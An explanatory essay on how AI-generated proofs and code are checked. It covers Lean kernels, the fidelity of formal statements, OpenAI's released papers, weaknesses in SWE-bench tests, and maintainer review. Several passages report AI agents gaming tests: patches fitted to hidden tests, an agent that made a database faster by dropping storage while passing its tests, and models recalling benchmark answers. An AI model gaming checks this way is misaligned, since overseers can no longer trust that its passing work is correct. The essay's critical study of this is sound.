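He then turned to con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under his close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof covers every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts. It shows that each collection has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret its objects as sets in a way that makes all its theorems true. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. Because this result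 covers everything con-leche accepts, the checker doesn't need to justify each step as it goes. It processes Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

This reasoning is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel would undermine that proof only if the proof depended on the bug, and other kernels can also check it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system able to express ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

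A faulty compiler could still turn a correct con-leche into an incorrect program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both checkers accept an invalid proof. Since October, Lean has included both, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

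### Should proof assistants store proofs?

The Collatz episode also revived an old argument about how to design proof assistants. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), by the developer of the rival system Isabelle, criticizes Lean's design on two points.

One objection to Lean is that its kernel does too much. Some proof assistants in Milner's tradition start from a handful of logical principles and derive everything else from them, including the kinds of definition that caused the trouble in Lean. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derived parts can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks those parts too. Lean's kernel handles such definitions directly, so an error there can let it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

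He also criticized stored proofs, comparing them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere on a trailer, only to find that it doesn't work when the main car breaks down. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Paulson published this criticism on 30 July, before nanoda caught all the further bugs from the search. Nanoda's success answers part of his criticism, although people had gone looking for those bugs, and nobody had relied on a false theorem because of them. De Moura replies that even the Collatz file needed two separate bugs in two programs. The Riemann proof is a better argument for storing proofs, because outsiders could run checkers they trusted on an exported file without running any of the author's code.

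Lean's developers seem to accept at least part of the point about the kernel. They are revising its logic to make checkers easier to write, and one contributor is working on simpler kernels. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends the proof assistant HOL Light, or Candle, a version of it that comes with a formal proof. Verified kernels are therefore possible under either design.

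### What people still have to trust

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) reports earlier work establishing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added is consistent. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. The paper shows that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also agree on which statements are provable across a large part of mathematics, which includes the Riemann hypothesis.

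Anyone who thinks that Lean's axioms are consistent and that the kernels worked correctly should accept the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers used Alpöge's proof to derive Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of a whole number's divisors. The inequality holds for every number above 5,040 if and only if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, some number above 5,040 would break the limit, and a finite calculation would show it. Lean's axioms could support that calculation, so they would both prove and disprove the hypothesis, which would make them inconsistent.

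According to Lean's page on Comparator, users must also trust the operating system, hardware and sandbox that the checks run on. A fault in one computer could corrupt a verdict, but it is unlikely to have affected the machines in Massachusetts, Waterloo and elsewhere in the same way.

Most people will rely on those who ran the checks. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By the standard he prefers, he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

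One reply is that a sceptic can repeat the check. Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands for testing it, so nobody has to take his word for the result. Mathematicians also rely on authority when they cite a theorem because a journal's referees approved it, and referees make mistakes. But repeating the check doesn't fully answer Friedman, because it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people can't understand or share isn't a proof at all. Their view still allows that the theorem could be true and that people could have good reason to believe it.

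The reply to Friedman is weaker if only a few institutions can repeat the check. The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, or about 37 hours of processor time, and con-leche needed about three and a half. Con-leche also needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have but little for a university server.

Formal proofs are growing quickly because people no longer have to write them by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI system produced 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. De Moura knows of one project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of over a billion. If export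 files grew in proportion, those for a billion lines would take up roughly 3.5 terabytes. De Moura acknowledges that the present way of running external checkers won't work at that size. Lean's developers plan to use more compact files and to let the checkers process only what has changed since the last run.

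## What does a checked proof leave for people to judge?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge the statement's fidelity, which is whether it means what its author intended. This took little work for the Riemann hypothesis, but for other theorems it can be harder than running the check.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. In his Xena Project post, Buzzard gives a Lean version that is false because it covers all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error is easy to miss because the formula and the condition on n match the theorem's. Lean compiles the statement anyway, because it is well formed.

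This mistake would waste an author's time but wouldn't mislead anyone for long, since Lean would reject every attempted proof. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the author had typed n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, the theorem would cover no cases, because no natural number is less than 0, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and others don't, so anyone translating a statement about natural numbers into formal language has to know which convention the writer follows. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence can have several faithful translations. AI models also sometimes leave out part of a sentence when they translate it.

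### How much code a reader has to check

A reader needs to know one fact about Lean to spot Buzzard's mistake. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and an error in any one of them can change the statement's meaning.

An early Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis came close to failing this way. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions with missing values are awkward to use in Lean, so its users fill the gaps with arbitrary values, such as 1/0 = 0. The statement made the usual exception for zeros at the negative even numbers, but none for 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts that when Loeffler announced the statement, Buzzard and fellow mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that the function must have some value there in Lean, and that nobody had chosen it or knew what it was. If it had been 0, then 1 would have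 counted as a zero with real part 1 instead of 1/2, and the statement would have been trivially false.

Loeffler and Stoll calculated the value as (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is about 0.577. This comes to about −0.98, so the statement happened to be right.

Some statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain yet. For example, Buzzard reports that in November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

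The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the "sporadic" groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

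He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean should have rejected the proof. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof isn't evidence against that kind of error.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated results on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the problems.

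Some of these are easy to judge. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room to rig the statement.

In other cases the code proves less than the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13%, whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and he suspects that some formalizations were unfinished when the company published. Readers could still get the wrong impression, because *OpenAI Math Collection*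 (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, puts a "Lean" badge on each group of papers with a formalization but doesn't show which theorem Lean checked.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, which is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and more than half of the released papers had no Lean code, so the mistake would probably have been in one of those by chance. OpenAI had warned that some unformalized results "could have issues". By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

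They also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later, Buzzard reported that many of the papers still had not been through all the basic tests, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

Authors can make the comparison easier. The appendix to *An asymptotic Jensen-Polya criterion for GRH* (2026) identifies the theorem that an AI system formalized, lists what the theorem assumes and records the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib. It also states that the theorem does not assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), so readers know what to look for in the code.

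### A correct theorem beside a wrong proof

Even if the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the paper's written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026) demonstrate this with a school-level theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

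A Lean proof can easily differ from the written proof when an AI system keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. The system succeeds if it finds any valid proof of the theorem, even one that doesn't follow the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI argues that a flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. One step bounds the derivatives of a function, which measure how sharply it changes. To bound derivatives up to order m, the paper uses derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs them up to order m + 5. In another step, the Lean proof uses a different method and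 gets a different bound on the fluid's pressure.

They don't claim that either written argument is wrong. The weaker theorem was enough for the rest of the Lean proof, so the main result still holds. But Lean hasn't checked the stronger bound in the paper, so a mathematician who uses it elsewhere can rely only on the written argument. OpenAI described its code as a formalization of the paper's results, which doesn't imply that the code translates every step.

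An AI system could translate the Lean proof back into English for comparison, but someone would still have to check that the English matches both the Lean code and the original argument.

### Can a machine guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook author who takes an equation with whole-number coefficients, several unknowns and one extra letter, n. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

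The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no such N. An AI system can still produce a version that Lean accepts, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This 0 is an arbitrary value used to fill a gap, as with the zeta function at 1. It makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the proof is then valid in Lean even though the textbook's N doesn't exist.

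A person can see the fault in this equation, but no program can detect it in every equation of this kind. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Deciding whether N exists is harder still. Even a machine that could always tell whether a given equation has a solution might have to test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, and no better method works for every equation. Other texts can define things with more layers of such conditions, and each layer can make the question harder. Since the number of layers has no limit, the paper describes faithful translation as harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem.

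This worst-case result rules out a translator that correctly handles every possible text, but it doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong or hard to check. A translator can also refuse unclear cases or write the doubtful assumption into the theorem, as in "if N exists, then…". The conditional theorem would no longer be the textbook's claim by the paper's strict standard, but readers could see what was missing.

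Their evidence from practice is more worrying. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked at one book for which Meta reported success on 56% of the target statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry folder, Brian Nugent found that the successful parts appeared to be exactly the ones already in Mathlib. These reports cover individual books, not all 26, but they show that AI models can pass many bad translations.

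### The gap in a magic-square proof

Formalization can also expose an error hidden in a written proof. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes this happening to his own work. He had written a 60-page paper on a well-known open problem about magic squares, grids of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. He claimed to prove that no 3 by 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers.

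A reviewer for a number theory journal declined to look for an error in Fukui's argument, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a mistake that is hard to find. The reviewer advised him to formalize the argument in Lean with the help of AI coding agents. Fukui had never written Lean before, but he spent the following months on the formalization.

Fukui's argument went step by step through k, the number of different primes of a certain type that divide the entries of the grid. Lean accepted the proof for k up to 2, but he couldn't complete the general step to larger k. In the paper, he had shown that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials, but he needed the stronger claim that their values were never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

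Lean required Fukui to write down the missing claim as a separate assumption, and he then saw for himself that his 60 pages never proved it. He now has a checked proof that the theorem holds if the claim is true.

GPT-6 Astra could repair the faulty proof about the cubic because the right factors were easy to find. No known proof could replace Fukui's proof of the magic-square theorem, so the gap in it stayed visible. Trying to formalize a written proof is therefore a better test of that proof when no other proof is easy to find.

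Readers who check only the axioms could still miss the gap. Fukui made the missing claim a condition of the theorem, so it appears in the theorem's statement and not in Lean's list of axioms. That list contains only the three standard axioms, as it might for a complete proof.

### Fixing the statement first

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already had a statement of it, so they didn't have to judge one that Alpöge had written himself. Fukui describes the people who wrote and vetted Mathlib's version years before the proof as the effective referees of the theorem. By the time of the proof, they had dealt with the problem at the pole, and the current statement makes an explicit exception for the number 1. A statement written in advance also can't have been adjusted to fit what a later proof shows, so Fukui thinks a statement chosen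 by the proof's author deserves more scrutiny.

He proposes a public registry of open problems stated in Lean. Any person or AI system could submit a proof, and a kernel and a comparison tool would check it against the registered statement. Formal Conjectures, a collection run by Google DeepMind, already holds many open problems in this form, including the one about magic squares.

Such a registry could change how prizes work. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a Millennium Prize. Fukui argues that these rules date from a time when nobody could check correctness directly, and that a prize committee could agree on the formal statement in advance.

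People can test a registered statement as well as read it. Calculating the zeta function's value at 1 was one such test. Another is to prove the statement equivalent to one with simpler definitions, such as Robin's inequality. People can also compare two versions written separately. An earlier Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis uses a different function, and Loeffler and Stoll suggested proving that version equivalent to theirs, though they had not tried. A mistake in one version would probably make the proof impossible.

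Registration works best for famous problems that existing libraries can express. For the Hodge conjecture, experts would first have to check the 10,000 lines of code behind the statement. In most ordinary papers, the author discovers the theorem while working on the proof, so nobody could have registered it in advance. Readers of those papers still have to compare the Lean statement with the written one and judge whether the theorem is important.

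## What does a passing test suite show about a program?

Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. For a sorting program, a test might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. A collection of tests, called a suite, is a partial specification because it covers only the inputs that somebody listed. A program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every list would pass the sorting test.

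### Too many inputs to try

A function that takes two whole numbers, each stored in 64 bits, has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none.

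Functions with few possible inputs are an exception. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and the same computer could try them all in under five seconds. For most programs, testers rely on similarities between inputs. A program that sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly probably runs the same instructions on 9, 4, 7. It may run different instructions on an empty list or a list with repeated entries, so experienced testers try those separately.

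### Finding the expected output

To write a test, someone has to know what the program should produce. This is easy when the program sorts a short list of numbers, but nobody may know the cheapest delivery schedule for 200 lorries. Programmers sometimes run the program once and record its output as the expected one. Such a test will detect later changes to the output, but if the recorded output was wrong, the test will fail when someone corrects the program.

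Researchers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever supplies the expected result. Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed ways of dealing with the problem in 2015. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, list four possible oracles for a bug fix: an existing test, a new test of the requirement, a reference version of the program, and a human reviewer. They point out that running more tests doesn't by itself confirm that the expected outputs are right.

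In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a property that every output should have, and a tool checks it on thousands of generated inputs, so nobody has to work out each answer in advance. For example, if a program compresses files, decompressing a compressed file should give back the original. The property may still cover only part of what the program should do, since a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it.

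*Metamorphic testing* compares the program's outputs on related inputs. In a town without one-way streets, the shortest route from the station to the museum should be as long as the shortest route back. If a route planner gives 3 kilometres one way and 4 the other, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong, even without a map. But a planner that adds a kilometre to every journey would pass this test.

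### What 3,000 passes show

Generated inputs also let testers estimate how often a program fails. Suppose a program fails on 0.1% of inputs. The chance that it passes 3,000 random tests in a row is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because after n tests without a failure the upper limit is about 3/n. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million passes in a row.

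The rule holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. For example, a program that divides by the difference between its two inputs crashes when they are equal. Two random 64-bit numbers are equal about once in 18 billion billion draws, so random testing will almost certainly miss the fault, even though users may enter equal numbers every day.

The rule also assumes that nobody fitted the program to the tests. A programmer who fixes each failure and reruns the same 3,000 inputs will eventually see no failures, even if each fix works for only one input. To use the rule again, the programmer would have to draw new inputs after the last fix.

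AI coding agents also revise their work until tests pass. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish tests that guided the work from tests that evaluators held back until it was finished. They cite a study of small programs in which novice human programmers also wrote fixes that fit the tests they had worked with but failed to generalize.

A pass also depends on the software that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on automatically repairing the interpreter for PHP, a programming language. The experiment used the repaired interpreter to help determine whether it passed its own tests.

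### Testing the tests

Programmers often measure a suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. But a test can run a line without checking what it does. In *mutation testing*, a tool looks for this weakness by making a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and rerunning the suite. If every test still passes, the suite would have missed that mistake. Some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so testers have to set those aside.

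Much of the recent evidence about the quality of tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives an AI model an *issue*, which reports a bug or requests a change, and the code from before the fix. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests failed on the old code and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass.

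One task concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to a function that accepts only text. The hidden tests tried only the password "secret". In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 AI-written patches that passed these tests but would fail if the password were stored as a number. The original human fix avoids this failure by converting numbers to text first.

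The AI model GPT-5 wrote stronger tests for all 500 tasks. Its first attempt exposed at least one wrong patch in each of 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run raised this only to 198. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch the ones that passed, which is a kind of mutation testing. This raised the number to 251, so most of the improvement over the first attempt came from checking results more carefully rather than from running more of the code.

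The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or about 20%. These came from the 30 highest-ranked AI systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand:

| Kind of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix, such as one that misses an unusual case | 35 |
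| Wrong type of data, as with the password | 7 |
| Mistake at the limit of a range | 6 |
| Counting off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. AI systems scored much lower on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified at the time. But strengthening the tests reduced scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

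### Would a better specification help?

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested patches that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for 500 tasks. The patches passed the hidden tests on 425 of the tasks. For each passing patch, an AI auditor tried to write a test that the original human fix passed and the model's patch failed. It succeeded for 134 of them, or 31.5%. *SWE-Proof* reports this as 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8% is the share of all 500 tasks.

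A patch may behave differently from the original fix and still be acceptable. Wu and colleagues note that two good patches may handle an input differently if the issue doesn't specify what should happen, so the 31.5% may include some acceptable patches. Yu and colleagues checked their own tests for this problem and found that, in 53 tasks, tests required details of the original fix. They corrected those tests before calculating their figure of 20%. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would have lowered the figure to 15%.

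Ma and colleagues also tried giving the model the issue along with a specification, written either in one of three formal languages or in EARS, a structured style of English for writing requirements. One bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, cut off part of some histograms. The formal specification for this case requires a box that contains every point and touches at least one point on each side. Unlike a test of one chart, it applies to every possible chart.

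| What the model received | Passed hidden tests | Also passed a further check |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| Formal specification (average of three languages) | 95.1% | 94.2% |

Almost all the patches written from a formal specification passed the further check, while many of those written from English did not. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. But the checks differed. In the formal case, the model had to prove that a version of its code met the specification, and AI judges confirmed that the patch matched that version. In the other cases, the auditor compared the patch with the original fix, so a harmless difference could count against the patch. They consider the formal check stronger because a proof covers every input, while the auditor only searches for one that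 makes the patch fail.

When the model first wrote its own formal specification, it passed the hidden tests on 83.8% to 85.6% of tasks, depending on the language, about the same as the 85.0% it passed when working from the issue alone. In a separate experiment, AI auditors approved only 56% of the specifications it wrote. Most of the faulty ones left out some of what the issue required.

### Tests written by AI agents

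A good test suite should accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI agents can write such suites. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages and used each task's official tests to label the patches correct or wrong. The agents then wrote their own tests from the issue and the unpatched code.

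The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests that on average rejected 89% of a task's wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the right ones. On 59% of the tasks, its tests failed on the old code and passed on the original fix, which is the check earlier benchmarks used. They also accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.2% of the tasks. This standard is demanding, since each task had about 133 patches and the tests had to judge all of them correctly. The researchers had also removed tasks that AI agents found easy.

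Some of the mistakes depend on how you read the issue. One task concerned Caddy, a web server that couldn't start when its settings listed several network addresses. The official tests checked the order of the addresses, but the agent's tests ignored it. The agent's tests also required an error message when the list was empty, which the official tests did not. The issue didn't mention either point. The agent's suite accepted a "wrong" patch and rejected a "right" one, but a person who had read only the issue might have written the same tests.

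### Right patches that fail

Official tests can also include unreasonable requirements. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks and remove those with faulty tests or unclear instructions. It later audited 138 of the remaining 500, choosing tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each audited task.

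The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that a correct patch didn't need. One task for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for better handling of type information in diagrams. Its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the task didn't describe. A task for the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a fix for three. The remaining faults were of other kinds.

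The 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. But the audit found faults in about 82 tasks, which is already 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because every task came from a fix that a project had accepted, though a project can accept a fix along with tests that fit only that fix.

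OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. One Django task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django added a setting with that name. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the original fixes word for word. A model can therefore pass an unfair test because it was trained on the answer, while a correct patch from a model that has never seen the project can fail.

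OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are so weak that incomplete work passes. The top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

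### What maintainers reject

Tests can also omit a requirement that everyone takes for granted. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an AI coding agent that made a database six times faster by making it stop storing data. The database passed its tests but was useless. A test that saved a record, restarted the database and looked for the record would probably have caught this.

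Software projects usually have maintainers who read each proposed patch, usually submitted as a pull request (PR), and decide whether to merge it into the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment with four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them.

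The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, divided the models' merge rates by this figure to adjust for inconsistency and strictness among reviewers, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed.

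Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed errors as well as poor style. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

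METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and only one task had a patch they would accept. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI had chosen tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are likely to be more common. METR's sample was also too small to support firm conclusions about the whole benchmark.

The AI coding company Cognition has tried to turn maintainers' judgment into a repeatable check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the company's first such benchmark, released in June. Maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing the criteria for grading a patch. A patch gets zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a merge, and otherwise earns points for the criteria it meets.

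Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and other checks limit which files it can change. The AI agent must also write its own tests, which must fail on the old code. For complex tasks, an AI model adapts the hidden tests to the patch, for example when the patch uses a different function name. This could prevent the kind of false rejection that OpenAI found in the Pylint task. Task writers also try to get a deliberately bad patch past their own criteria, then write a valid but unusual patch to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

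In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. At release, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%.

Some of the criteria concern how easily people could change the code later. One task in the June version asked for a new function that prints warnings. To print a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and an older method for the rest. Users would see the correct message, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the patch.

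## Which features of mathematics carry over to software and the physical world?

Seven features of mathematics let outsiders certify the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. The statement takes a few lines, although the proof takes 17 million. The rules of logic are fixed, and small kernels could apply them. Programmers had already repaired the kernels' known bugs. The same files would have produced the same result whoever wrote them, and strangers could easily repeat the check. The proof reused lemmas, smaller theorems that other people had already proved, and nobody had to measure anything to check it.

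| Feature | Software | Physical systems | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement much shorter than the proof | For some properties, such as "never crashes" | For narrow claims, such as a stopping distance | Rarely, since the statute is often the shortest statement |
| Fixed rules | Yes, for a given language or processor | Nature's rules are fixed, but models approximate them | Legislatures and courts change them |
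| Small, sound kernel | Yes | For proofs about a model | For calculations |
| Verdict ignores the author | Yes | For proofs about a model | For calculations, but a ruling's force depends on who issues it |
| Cheap repetition | Yes | For proofs, but not for crash tests | For calculations, but not for trials |
| Reusable lemmas | Yes, if the assumptions match | Yes, if the conditions match | Sometimes, but one word can have different meanings in two statutes |
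| No measurement | Yes, if the hardware works as described | No | No, because someone must establish the facts |

### Specifying a sorting program

Requiring only that a sorting program's output is in order lets through a program that always returns an empty list, so the specification also has to require that the output is a permutation of the input, with the same number of each entry. If the input is a and the output is b, the two requirements are:

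b<sub>1</sub> ≤ b<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ b<sub>n</sub>

count(x, b) = count(x, a) for every x

A sorting program is correct if its output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same items as the input, including any repeats. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions, because the smallest number has to come first, then the next smallest, and so on. These two conditions are enough to specify the correct output whether the program has ten lines of code or ten thousand.

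A proof can show that a sorting program works on every possible list without running it on any of them. Insertion sort, for example, starts with an empty list, which is already sorted, and inserts the entries one at a time, each in its place among those already sorted. If inserting an entry into a sorted list always gives a sorted list with just that entry added, the program is correct for one entry, therefore for two, and so on for any length.

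The specification doesn't limit how long the program takes, so a program could try every possible order until it found the right one. For 20 different numbers, that could take 77 years at a billion orders a second.

Many programs have no short specification. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives the example of the French national railway's payroll, which used more than 3,000 pay rates. It also observes that the specification of a large system is often about as long as the system itself. Reading the specification may then be no easier than reading the program, so people often prove one short property of a large program instead.

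### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is the small core of an operating system, which controls what each program can do and which parts of memory it can use. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code does only what its specification allows. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about 435 lines per person-year. The proof has 200,000 lines, 23 for every line of code.

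The original proof assumed that the processor worked as described, that the start-up code and some hand-written machine-level code were correct, and that the compiler translated the C code faithfully. Researchers later removed the compiler assumption by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

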